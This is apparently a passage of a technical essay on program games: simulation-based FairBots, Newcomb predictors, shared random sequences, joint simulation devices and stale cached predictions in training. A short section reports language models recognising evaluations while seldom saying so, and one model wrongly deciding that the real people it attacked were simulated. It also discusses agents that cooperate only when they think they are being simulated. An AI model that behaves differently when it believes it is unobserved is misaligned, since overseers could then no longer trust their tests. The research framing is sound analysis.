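
Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Filan objects that much of what an agent meets isn't strategic, such as a water bottle. An agent has no reason to reward a bottle for cooperating. Oesterheld replies that an unconditional cooperator could be the last program in a chain of simulations that stops at random. Tit-for-tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and people still consider it a sensible strategy.

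The fault is hard to repair. FairBot would need to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if FairBot defected. In a repeated game, a player can find out by defecting once and watching what happens, but in a program game each player acts only once, and it isn't clear what "a version of FairBot that defects" would be. If FairBot shows the opponent a different program, it learns only how the opponent treats that program.

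A cruder test is to run the opponent against a program that always defects, and to defect if the opponent cooperates even there. Suppose FairBot makes this test after its coin toss and before the usual simulation. The test always finishes because the constant defector runs nobody. But a partner with the same code also cooperates with a constant defector whenever its coin says so, and FairBot then mistakes it for an unconditional cooperator. The probability of cooperation between two such programs satisfies

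*p* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − ε)*p*,

so *p* = 1/(2 − ε), which is only 51% at ε = 0.05. A test that is wrong 5% of the time does this much damage because each run in the chain repeats it, and one mistake anywhere passes "defect" all the way up. If FairBot runs the test three times and defects only when the opponent cooperates in all three, *p* rises to 99.8%.

Programs that search for proofs face the same difficulty against the epsilon-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues' paper, cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against constant defectors. The epsilon-grounded FairBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with constant defectors with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore studies a PrudentBot that only requires the opponent to defect against constant defectors with probability at least θ. If θ is at most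 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects. At ε = 0.05, PrudentBot then gets 1.15 and FairBot gets 0.95, whereas each would get 3 from mutual cooperation.

A simpler proof-searching program needs no such allowance. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. The proof for FairBot is short, because FairBot either cooperates by default or runs the prover and copies its move, and in both cases it cooperates if the prover does. The prover therefore cooperates, and so does FairBot. Programmers who chose these two methods independently would still get 3 each, whereas the exact-copy program defects against both.

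### A Newcomb predictor that sometimes skips the check

The same coin can stop a predictor in Newcomb's problem. With probability ε, this predictor fills the opaque box unchecked. Otherwise it runs the agent and fills the box if the agent one-boxes. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, its average payoff is

1,000,000(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*).

The agent's expected payoff rises with *p* as long as ε is below 0.999. Even if the predictor skipped the check 99 times in 100, always one-boxing would earn $1,000,000 on average, while always two-boxing would earn $991,000.

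The agent may also run the predictor before choosing. At ε = 0.05, the results are:

| Agent | Chance of a full box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Runs the predictor and does as it forecasts | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Runs the predictor and does the opposite | 51.3% | $513,333 |
| Runs the predictor and takes both boxes anyway | 5% | $51,000 |
| Always two-boxes | 5% | $51,000 |

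The agent that does whatever the predictor forecasts had two consistent outcomes in the original problem. Here it always reaches the better outcome, because the predictor forecasts one-boxing by default. If the default were two-boxing, it would always two-box and get $1,000. An agent that always one-boxes depends much less on the default and would still average $950,000.

For the contrary agent, let *f* be the probability that a run of the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent starts its own run of the predictor, with fresh coin tosses, and does the opposite of the answer. It therefore one-boxes with probability 1 − *f*. The predictor forecasts one-boxing if it skips the check or if the simulated agent one-boxes:

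*f* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *f*), so *f* = 1/(2 − ε).

With a depth limit, this agent's forecast switched each time the limit rose by one. Using the coin amounts to choosing the limit at random, and the probability of choosing an even number is 1/(2 − ε). As ε shrinks, *f* approaches 1/2.

The predictor still can't tell what this agent will do in a given round. It forecasts one-boxing in 51.3% of rounds, close to the 48.7% in which the agent one-boxes. But the forecast and the action come from separate coin tosses, so they match in only about half of all rounds. Being unpredictable doesn't help the agent, which earns about half as much as one that always takes one box.

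A planner that runs the predictor once for each choice could still run forever. Each check would start two more runs of the predictor, and at ε = 0.05 the coin would stop too few of them to keep the number of runs from growing.

### Reasoning as a possible copy

An agent that knows the set-up may still not know whether it is in the real game or a simulation. The 75% accurate predictor of Cooper and colleagues is a simple case. It stops simulating with probability ε = 1/2, and its default is then another coin toss. On average, always one-boxing earns $750,000 and always two-boxing earns $251,000.

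The names of the two rules for estimating the chance of being the copy come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about a person who wakes once or twice and can't remember whether they have woken before.

- *Thirding* counts runs and gives 1/3, which makes one-boxing worth $332,667 more than two-boxing.
- *Halfing* divides the probability of a simulation equally between the two runs and gives 1/4, which makes one-boxing worth $249,250 more.

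Both rules recommend one-boxing, but only thirding guarantees that the agent will favour whichever of the two policies earns more. This is because a game contains 1.5 runs of the agent on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, exactly the difference between the two policies' average payoffs.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference because the possible gain and loss are closer in size. Suppose an agent faces an epsilon-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.6, which simulates the agent in 40% of games. Cooperating raises the payoff by 3 if the agent is the simulated copy and lowers it by 1 if the agent is real.

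| Rule | Chance of being the copy | Value of cooperating over defecting | Choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 2/7 | +1/7 | cooperate | 3.0 |
| Halfing | 1/5 | −1/5 | defect | 2.8 |

A causal decision theorist who uses thirding cooperates whenever ε is below 2/3, as the best policy does. One who uses halfing cooperates only when ε is below 1/2.

When two grounded FairBots play each other, simulated runs greatly outnumber real ones. At ε = 0.05, a chain contains 20 runs on average and only the outermost is real, so by counting runs, each has a 5% chance of being the one whose output directly counts. Cooper and colleagues compare a run of such a program to a round in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. A player in that game can't tell which round is the last, so it can never safely defect.

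The argument from being a copy has limits. Cooper and colleagues require the predictor's response to change smoothly with the policy. The predictor with a coin meets this condition because its chance of filling the box, ε + (1 − ε)*p*, is linear in *p*. A predictor that fills the box only if *p* is at least 0.99 doesn't meet it, because its response jumps at that threshold.

A finite number of simulations can reproduce some continuous responses exactly. Suppose another player cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2*p*<sup>2</sup> − (4/3)*p*<sup>3</sup> when the agent cooperates with probability *p*. The agent can treat that player as simulating it three times, then doing what most of the runs did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. No finite number of runs would exactly reproduce the response √(0.8*p* + 0.1), though a large number could come close.

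Their results also require each action to use its own random numbers, so they don't cover a predictor that uses the agent's random numbers. The argument also seems to need a copy that runs. If a compiler works out the forecast without running the agent, there is no simulated copy that the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might treat the forecast as a copy anyway, on the grounds that anything certain to act as the agent does should count as one. Neal's version of the argument requires a copy to have the same experiences as the agent, and someone who accepts that requirement could reject this suggestion. A change made only to save computing time would then make a causal decision theorist switch from one-boxing to two-boxing.

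### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

FairBot's code is tit-for-tat squeezed into a single decision, and Oesterheld extends the idea to other two-player games. Any strategy for a repeated game that looks only at the opponent's last move consists of a first move and a rule for reacting, and it becomes a program as follows:

```
program(opponent):
    with probability epsilon: return first_move
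    last = opponent(program)
    return reaction(last)
```

When two such programs play each other, the innermost run corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, the run above it to the second, and so on up to the real run. The number of rounds is random, as if the game ended with probability ε after each round.

Oesterheld proved that these programs inherit properties of the strategies they are based on. One is exploitability, or how much more an opponent can get than the player does. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses the first round 0 to 4 and draws every later round. With ε = 0.05, a game lasts 20 rounds on average, so the loss comes to 0.2 a round. When the epsilon-grounded FairBot plays the same defector, it gets 0.95 and the defector gets 1.15, also a difference of 0.2.

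Other reactions make sense when players can cooperate to different degrees. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld mentions strategies that are always slightly more cooperative than the opponent's last move. Suppose players in the prisoner's dilemma can divide their effort into tenths, each of which either earns the player 0.1 or gives the other player 0.3. A program could give nothing with probability ε and otherwise simulate its opponent and give one tenth more than it does, up to the maximum. When two such programs play each other, they need ten levels of simulation to get from giving nothing to full cooperation. At ε = 0.05, many chains of simulations end before that, and the programs give 76% of the maximum on average. At ε = 0.01, they give 95%.

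So a smaller ε can increase cooperation here, whereas two FairBots cooperate fully at any value of ε. Another weakness of the generous rule is that an opponent can always give nine tenths, keep the last tenth for itself, and still receive as much from this program as an opponent that gives everything.

Choosing the default is harder in games with several good outcomes. Suppose two players gain only if they pick the same one of two plans, and each prefers a different plan. Each submits a program that picks its player's favourite with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its choice. The two real runs use separate random draws, so one chain of simulations may end on the first plan and the other on the second. The programs then choose different plans in about half of all games, and the players gain nothing in those games. A common default would solve this, but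 the players would have to agree on it beforehand.

Looking only at the opponent's last move also rules out some well-known strategies. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats the player's own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it requires knowing both players' last moves. *Grim trigger* defects forever once the opponent has defected, so it requires the whole history. A single simulation of the opponent isn't enough for either strategy, because it returns only one action. The program could recover its own last move by simulating itself as well, but each run would then start two more.

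## Running several simulations at once

A program that simulates both itself and its opponent, or that simulates two opponents, needs two simulations in each run. Suppose each run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts both simulations. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. At ε = 0.05, the first run starts an average of 1.9 runs, those start 3.6 more, those start 6.9 more, and so on.

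Let *f* be the probability that a run ever finishes. A run finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so *f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*<sup>2</sup>. This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and *f* is the smaller one.

| ε | New runs started per run | Chance of finishing | Average number of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 5.3% | infinite |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 33% | infinite |
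| 0.50 | 1.0 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 100% | 4 |

So if a planner runs Newcomb's predictor once for each choice and ε = 0.05, the predictor returns a forecast in only one round in 19. Cooper and colleagues show that any program of this kind may run forever if it starts more than one simulation on average. To prevent this, a programmer could set ε above 1/2, but the program would then answer without simulating anyone in more than half of games.

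### When one simulation is enough

Programs can sometimes handle two opponents with a single simulation. In one three-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives 1 to every player, including the cooperator, and defecting gives 2 to the defector alone. Each program simulates one of the other two at random and copies its action. If one player always defects and ε = 0.05, each of the others defects about 90% of the time. The defector gains 1 from its own defection but loses about 1.8 from theirs, so it does worse than if it had cooperated. Cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3.

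This works because nobody has to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give another game in which one player does:

| Player | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | cooperate | every player gains 3 |
| 2 or 3 | defect | that player alone gains 8 |
| 1 | cooperate | none |
| 1 | punish 2 | player 2 loses 3 and player 3 gains 3 |
| 1 | punish 3 | player 3 loses 3 and player 2 gains 3 |

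If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Player 2 can gain an extra 5 by defecting. Punishment by player 1 reduces player 2's payoff by 3, and so does a defection by player 3, so deterring player 2 takes both.

Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 half the time and player 3 the other half, and punishes whichever it sees defect. If player 2 defects, player 3 defects in return, so player 1 sees a defection whichever player it simulates. It therefore punishes player 2 only half the time, and player 2 gains 5 from defecting but loses only 3 on average. To deter player 2, player 1 would have to simulate it at least five times in six. It would have to simulate player 3 just as often to deter it too, which is impossible with one simulation per run.

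### Random numbers as an input

Cooper and colleagues treat randomness as part of a program's input, whereas most programs request a random number when they need one. Each program receives an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its inputs determine everything it does. A program that simulates another can therefore choose which random numbers to pass to it.

Their program works as follows:

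1. It looks for the first number in its sequence below ε. The count of numbers before that one, T, is the number of earlier steps.
2. If T is 0, it returns a fixed first move.
3. Otherwise, it simulates every player's program, including its own, at each earlier step. For step 1 it removes the first T numbers from the sequence, for step 2 the first T − 1, and so on. For the last earlier step it removes only one.
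4. It applies its strategy to the resulting list of actions, as if they were the history of a repeated game.

All the simulated programs look for the same small number, so every branch of the tree ends at that number. Each simulation receives a shorter sequence than the run that started it, so the nesting cannot go deeper than T.

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.05, and both receive the sequence 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, 0.47 and so on. The fourth number is the first below 0.05, so T is 3 and the real game is step 4.

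| Step | Sequence that both programs receive | Steps they simulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02, 0.47, … | none |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.02, 0.47, … | 1 |
| 3 | 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, 0.47, … | 1 and 2 |
| 4 (real) | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, 0.47, … | 1, 2 and 3 |

Suppose both programs use grim trigger, which the epsilon-grounded programs couldn't do. At step 1 both find 0.02 at the front and cooperate. At step 2 they cooperate again because both cooperated at step 1. The same happens at step 3 and in the real game, so each player gets 3.

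Suppose B's programmer makes it defect whenever it finds exactly one earlier step. B then defects at step 2. A's program detects this at step 3 and defects, both there and in the real game. B gets at most 1, even though it first defected in a simulation.

The programs also finish against many other kinds of opponents. For example, an opponent that runs A once and passes on its whole sequence still finishes, because A removes at least one number each time.

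### Why the number of later steps stays hidden

At step 3, the programs in this example receive a sequence that begins with 0.31. If 0.31 had been the first number of the original sequence, they would receive the same input, and step 3 would be the real game. Nothing in the input shows that A removed 0.62. So a program can work out how many steps came before it but not how many come after.

Any step that the game reaches is the real one with probability ε, whatever the rest of the sequence contains. With a depth limit, by contrast, the opponent could tell from the counter which run was real. In the prisoner's dilemma against grim trigger, defecting at a given step gains 1 if the step is real. If it is simulated, the opponent sees the defection and defects from then on, so the player gets 1 instead of 3. At ε = 0.05, defecting changes the player's payoff by an average of 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 ×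 2 = −1.85. Cooperation is better up to ε = 2/3, the same limit as for the epsilon-grounded FairBot.

An agent that plans and understands the set-up should therefore cooperate. Standard training still pushes agents toward defection, because it credits only the real action. A learner that draws a new random number at each step ends up always defecting, and averages 1.15 against grim trigger at ε = 0.05.

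The result changes if the learner bases its random choices on a number that comes after the stopping point, such as 0.47 in the example. Every shortened sequence contains that number, so the learner makes the same choice at every step, either to cooperate or to defect. If the opponent simulates the learner with the same sequence, training favours cooperation, as it does against an epsilon-grounded FairBot when the simulated and real learners share their random numbers.

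### Reusing results

The method always finishes, but it can take a very long time. In the example, A's real run starts six simulations, some of which start others, for a total of 27 runs including A's own. Each further step triples the total. At ε = 0.05, more than a third of games have at least 20 earlier steps, and a game with 20 needs about 3.5 billion runs for each player.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite, even though each game finishes with probability 1. This happens because the number of runs grows with each step faster than the chance of reaching that step falls.

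Almost all of this work is repetition, because each step involves only two different simulations, one of A and one of B, however many times the programs run them. *Memoization* means storing the result of a computation and reusing it when exactly the same computation comes up again. With it, 20 earlier steps require 40 simulations instead of billions.

The second half of the theorem is that, with memoization, the expected running time is finite and polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value any program uses, provided each strategy can process a history in time polynomial in the history's length. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average number of different simulations is 2(1 − ε)/ε, which is 38 at ε = 0.05 and 198 at ε = 0.01. If a strategy's running time is proportional to the history's length, the total running time grows at most with the square of 1/ε.

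Memoization doesn't change the players' incentives unless a program can measure how long its simulations take. A stored result comes from the same program, opponents and random numbers, so running the simulation again would give the same answer. Every program a player might submit therefore earns what it would have earned without memoization, and the rewards used in training are the same.

The match has to be exact, though. If the programmer reused a result from a different random sequence, two separate samples of an opponent's behaviour would become one, which can let an agent gain by cheating. A trained network also becomes a different program whenever its weights change.

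Unlike the compiler shortcut described earlier, which works out the forecast without running any agent, memoization still runs each distinct simulation once. An agent that cooperates because it might be a simulated copy therefore still has that reason to cooperate.

In Newcomb's problem, this method ends the regress, but the planner still takes both boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the box if the first number is below ε, and otherwise removes that number and runs the planner on the rest. The planner passes the same sequence to both of its calls to the predictor, so memoization reduces them to one. Because the planner takes both boxes, it averages only $51,000 at ε = 0.05.

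### Equilibria with a shared sequence

If all the players receive the same sequence, their programs simulate the same history. This is like a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round and in which only the last round counts. Cooper and colleagues prove that players can sustain almost everything here that they can in a repeated game.

The exact condition uses each player's *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. If the players could together reach a combination of payoffs, possibly as an average over several outcomes, and it gives every player more than its minimax payoff, these programs can achieve it in equilibrium when ε is small enough. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*.

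In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than that, and so does an arrangement in which one player averages 3.6 and the other 1.2. Programs that simulate each other can therefore enforce an unfair deal as firmly as a fair one.

Each program also has its own private random sequence, and a program that used it could act one way in the simulation and another in the real game. The theorem therefore needs the simulation to return a special mark instead of an action if the simulated program reads its private numbers. The other players can then punish that program. This rule applies whether or not the numbers affected the result, because no algorithm can decide that in general.

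Punishing players for using private numbers can penalize harmless uses. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a player choosing a password. If the player uses the shared numbers, everyone who simulates the choice learns the password, but if it uses private numbers, the others may punish it. He suggests that the players could instead punish anyone who misuses the password.

Filan objects that everyone has to agree on a source of random numbers and how to read it. The original epsilon-grounded programs needed no such agreement. If the players choose different values of ε, the simulations still end, at the first random number below all of them, but they no longer correspond to a repeated game. If the players use different public sequences, they no longer have shared randomness.

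The players could also create a sequence themselves. Each puts a random string of bits into its program, and the programs combine the strings to seed a random number generator. No player can bias the result as long as the others choose their strings uniformly. But a finite string allows only finitely many sequences, so there is a longest possible game. A program that could identify the last step of that game would defect there. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long strings, finding this step takes too much computation.

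### Equilibria without a shared sequence

Without a shared random sequence, each program uses its own random numbers to simulate everyone. Each player's simulated history is consistent, but it differs from the other players' histories. Oesterheld describes two players who are supposed to punish a third, Alice. One simulates a history in which Alice defected and both punished her, while the other simulates one in which everybody cooperated. In the real game, only the first player punishes Alice.

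This causes no problem if each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Average payoffs then depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on whether the actions coincide. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness, though it covers only payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently.

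The punishment game belongs here too. Player 1 looks through its simulated history and punishes whoever defected first. Players 2 and 3 defect if anyone has defected. Suppose player 2 defects with probability *q*. It gains 5*q*. Each of the others sees a defection with probability at least *q*(1 − ε), and their responses cost player 2 three points each. The average gain from defecting is therefore at most

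5*q* − 6*q*(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.05 this is −0.7*q*, and at ε = 0.2 it is +0.2*q*. It is zero at ε = 1/6, so cooperation holds up to that value. The players can now deter both defectors because each program simulates all the others at every earlier step, which reveals who defected first.

### Three pirates

Other games require the players to punish together. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

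- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one or more defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing.
- If only one hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10. A lone lawyer can't stop a defector.
- If at least two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

With a shared sequence, cooperation is an equilibrium. A pirate who defects gains 4 if the step is real, which has probability ε. Otherwise the step is simulated, the other two see the defection and hire lawyers, and the defector loses 1. Defecting therefore doesn't raise the pirate's expected payoff if ε is at most 1/5.

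Without a shared sequence, pirate 1 can profit by defecting with probability 3/4. She bases the decision on the number just after the stopping point, which is the same at every step, so in any one simulated history she either always defects or never does. Each of the other pirates therefore has at most a 3/4 chance of seeing her defect, however many steps they simulate. If she decided anew at each step, they would almost certainly see her defect in a long history.

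The other pirates have two ways to respond:

| Response to seeing a defection | What pirate 1 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a lawyer | 9 if both see it (probability 9/16), otherwise 14 or 10, which averages 13 | 10.75 |
| Defect | 14 when she defects, and 10 when she cooperates if neither saw a defection (probability 1/16) | 10.66 |

If she defects with probability 3/4, she does better than 10 against either response, and mixing the two doesn't help the others. Universal cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium of these programs. If she always defected, the lawyers would hold her to about 9, and if she defected half the time, the second response would leave her with about 8.25.

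The difficulty comes from seeing only a sample of Alice's or the pirate's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues contrast their approach with that of DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), who assume that programs reveal the probabilities of their actions. Under that assumption, a single simulation would expose a pirate who defects three times in four.

### What other simulating programs can do

Programs that simulate in other ways can sustain some outcomes that these can't. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If sent, the $3 doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or plays fair and returns $4, which leaves player 1 with $4 and player 2 with $2.

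Suppose player 2 is greedy with probability *q*, and player 1 simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair. Player 2 averages (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars, which is $2.25 at *q* = 1/4, more than the $2 it gets by always being fair. If player 1 instead simulates it twice with separate random numbers and requires both runs to be fair, the average becomes (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>(2 + 4*q*), and player 2 does best by always being fair.

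The double check finishes because player 2's best program returns "fair" without simulating anyone, so player 1 could run it thousands of times. If both players needed to simulate each other, using separate random numbers would bring back the growing tree of simulations.

The pirates can't be rescued this way. Cooper and colleagues define a broad class of programs that use the other programs only by running them, and show that none can make all three pirates cooperate without shared randomness. In outline:

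1. Call the depth of a program's nested simulations its step. A player who deviates from some step onwards goes unnoticed by players at the same step or an earlier one.
2. Take the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose she defects from there on. To deter her with lawyers, pirate 2 must be at a later step with probability at least 3/4.
3. Pirate 2 could then defect from that later step on. To deter him, pirate 1 must be at a still later step with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice in point 2.

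The alternative punishment, defecting in return, fails because pirate 1 would average at least 0.75 × 14 = 10.5.

Cooper and colleagues identify almost exactly which equilibria are possible for their own programs without shared randomness. For the broader class of programs, they have only a condition that every equilibrium must meet. In two-player games, many efficient outcomes that give each player more than their minimax payoff meet it, but nobody has shown that programs can achieve all of them. Cooper and colleagues also sketch a program that takes several samples at earlier steps and lets players have different chances of being at each step, and they conjecture, without proof, which equilibria it could sustain.

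### Simulating the whole game together

The agents can avoid both the branching and the mismatched histories if someone else runs the simulation for all of them. Kovarik and colleagues study this setup in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. A device takes the agents' source code, simulates them playing the game against each other, and shows all of them the result before they act.

A single simulation isn't enough. Agents who see a simulation in the prisoner's dilemma would know that they are in the real game, and defect. So the simulated agents must have access to the device as well, and each time someone uses it, it has a small chance of refusing, say 1%. A game then proceeds as follows:

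1. The device starts a simulation, within which it starts another, until it refuses.
2. The agents at the deepest level act without having seen anything.
3. The agents one level up see what happened and act. This continues upwards, with each level seeing all those below it.
4. The real agents see the full history and act. Only their actions determine the payoffs.

Every agent is in a single chain of simulations, so adding players doesn't create branches. At a 1% chance of refusal, the chain has 99 simulations on average. Cooper and colleagues' programs with a shared sequence can be seen as getting the same effect without a central device.

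Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one in which players value later rounds less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. If the device runs a requested simulation with probability *p*, the real game is the *k*th level from the bottom with probability *p*<sup>*k*−1</sup>(1 − *p*). Round *k* of the repeated game has a weight equal to this probability when each round counts *p* times as much as the one before. Any set of strategies therefore earns the same average payoffs in both games, so the folk theorem applies to this game too.

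The possible outcomes include bad ones. For example, one agent could demand that the other accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to matter less in practice, because people would have to agree to use the device and would do so only if they expected to gain.

The equivalence also holds for an agent reasoning from inside the game. Before acting, it sees how many simulations lie below it but not how many lie above. If the chance of refusal is 1%, the agent should assign a 1% probability to being real, whatever number it has seen. Against grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting changes its expected payoff by 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97. An agent sees any given number of simulations at most once in a game, so thirding and one common form of halfing agree on this probability. The argument also doesn't depend on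 the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because the other agent observes the simulated action and responds to it.

A limited budget weakens the result. Suppose the device agrees with probability 0.8 up to three times and then always refuses. In 51.2% of games, the real agents see three simulations and know that they are real. They defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and the same argument then applies to each earlier level in turn, as it does with a fixed counter.

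### The agents must not be able to tell

Everything here assumes that a simulation looks the same to the agents as the real game. An agent that could tell them apart would cooperate only in the simulations.

Kovarik and colleagues see no obstacle in principle for software. An AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, and the device can supply the same bits whether the agent is real or simulated. They also argue that a real AI agent and a simulated one can run on the same computer in the same way, so the agent would have no difference in consciousness to notice. This is their reply to the objection that a simulated mind wouldn't be conscious and that a conscious agent would know the difference.

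The practical difficulty of hiding which runs are real depends on the task. In one example, Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. Both submit programs to a trusted third party, Cecile, who runs the joint simulation and donates whatever the real runs return. The programs receive only lists of numbers, so they can't tell which runs are real unless Cecile's computer has a security flaw. If the agents instead had to log in to their owners' bank accounts and make the payments, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

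Language models can often recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Such awareness undermines joint simulation only if the model can also recognise when a situation is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that another Anthropic model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It had reached the same conclusion during an incident in which the people were real.

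## Predicting from stored behaviour of an earlier policy

A predictor can avoid running the agent by looking up what the agent did before. The environment records the policy's actions during training, and when it has to fill the box, it consults a *cached rollout*, a record from some number of updates ago. The lookup doesn't start another program, so simulations can't nest, even if the agent runs the predictor before choosing. But the forecast describes the policy as it was before later training changed it.

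### Logs, fitted models and snapshots

The simplest store is a log of situations and the actions the policy took in them. To predict an action, the predictor finds the entries that match the current situation and uses either the action from one chosen at random or the most common action among them. It can't make a prediction for a situation that isn't in the log.

A model fitted to the log can fill such gaps. Neal describes a predictor for people that sorts participants into categories, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and predicts that each participant will choose what most people in their category have chosen. For a trained policy, the categories would be based on features of the situation or the prompt.

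A frozen snapshot is a copy of the policy's weights from an earlier update. It can respond to any situation, but the predictor has to run it, which can bring the regress back. If the snapshot decides by running the predictor, and that predictor runs the same snapshot, neither finishes. The chain ends if each snapshot can run only the predictor that existed when it was saved, because that predictor uses a still earlier snapshot. With a lag of 100 updates, a policy at update 1,000 then starts a chain of at most ten snapshots. The last is the untrained policy, which needs a default forecast because there is no earlier snapshot to run.

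| Store | What happens at forecast time | Covers new situations | Can nest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | lookup | no | no |
| Fitted model | evaluation of the model | yes, by generalising | no |
| Frozen snapshot | a run of the old weights | yes | yes, if the old policy runs the predictor |

All three differ from memoization because training has since changed the policy. They also differ from the twins in Alexander and colleagues' environments, which train alongside the agent.

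An agent that can read its record may be able to work out the forecast. Neal makes this point about a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty. Supporters of evidential and causal decision theory mostly agree that she should then take both. The same applies to an agent that can see from its log that it two-boxed 100 updates ago.

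### The drift to two-boxing

Let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the policy one-boxes after *t* updates, and suppose the predictor picks a random log entry from *L* updates earlier. The average reward at update *t* is

1,000,000*p*<sub>t−L</sub> + 1,000(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>).

The current policy affects only the second term, so raising *p*<sub>t</sub> lowers the reward at a rate of $1,000. With a fresh copy, crediting the copy's action as well as the real one turned this into a gain of $999,000. That correction no longer applies, because the current policy did not produce the forecast. A programmer could still credit the stored action as if the current policy had taken it. This would push the policy towards one-boxing, but the benefit would come *L* updates after the round that supplied the reward.

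Evolution strategies don't help either, because every version of the weights faces the same stored forecast, and those that two-box more often score higher.

Suppose a policy has long one-boxed 99% of the time and the lag is 100 updates. Starting at update 0, each update lowers the one-boxing rate by one percentage point until the rate reaches zero.

| Update | One-boxing now | One-boxing 100 updates earlier | Average reward |
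|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | $990,010 |
| 50 | 49% | 99% | $990,510 |
| 100 | 0% | 99% | $991,000 |
| 150 | 0% | 49% | $491,000 |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | $1,000 |

The reward rises by $990 over the first 100 updates, and a developer watching it would see nothing wrong. It then falls by $990,000 over the next 100. By then the policy has stopped one-boxing, and the reward signal does not reverse the change.

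A learner that estimates action values may return to one-boxing for a while when the first empty box lowers its estimate for two-boxing below its older estimate for one-boxing. But the boxes stay empty for about another 100 updates because the log already contains two-boxing. The learner alternates between the two actions as both estimates fall, and the predictor later fills about half of the boxes based on this mixed record.

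*Performative* reinforcement learning studies environments that respond to the deployed policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that repeated retraining with a suitable penalty term settles on a stable policy if rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extended this to environments that also depend on their own previous state, such as users who gradually get used to a recommender system.

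A policy is *performatively stable* if it is a best response to the environment that results from deploying it permanently. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is performatively stable, just as only two-boxing is strongly ratifiable. Rank and colleagues' fastest method combines data from several deployments and gives the environment time to adjust between retrainings. In Newcomb's problem, a method that reaches stability with less retraining would only reach two-boxing sooner.

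The penalty term can matter more than the method. It subtracts λ/2 times the sum of the squared action probabilities, which favours an even mixture of actions. In a single-round Newcomb's problem, the stable probability of one-boxing is then 1/2 − 500/λ, or zero if λ is 1,000 or less. At λ = 10,000 the policy averages $450,550, but only because the penalty makes it act partly at random, so that it one-boxes 45% of the time.

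### When later rewards count

One-boxing can be worthwhile for an agent that values rewards from later updates. Suppose it values reward one update from now at a fraction *g* of reward today. Each time it one-boxes, it adds an entry to the log that leads the predictor, on average, to fill one more box *L* updates later. The agent gives up $1,000 now for a later gain it values at *g*<sup>L</sup> × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is worthwhile when *g*<sup>L</sup> is greater than 0.001.

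At *g* = 0.95 and *L* = 100, the later box is worth $5,921 today, so one-boxing is worth $4,921 more than taking both boxes. At *L* = 200, the later box is worth $35, and the agent does better by taking both. In the prisoner's dilemma against one's own stored action, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 later, so cooperating is better only if *g*<sup>L</sup> exceeds 1/3.

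| Value of reward one update later (*g*) | Longest lag at which one-boxing pays | Longest lag at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 65 | 10 |
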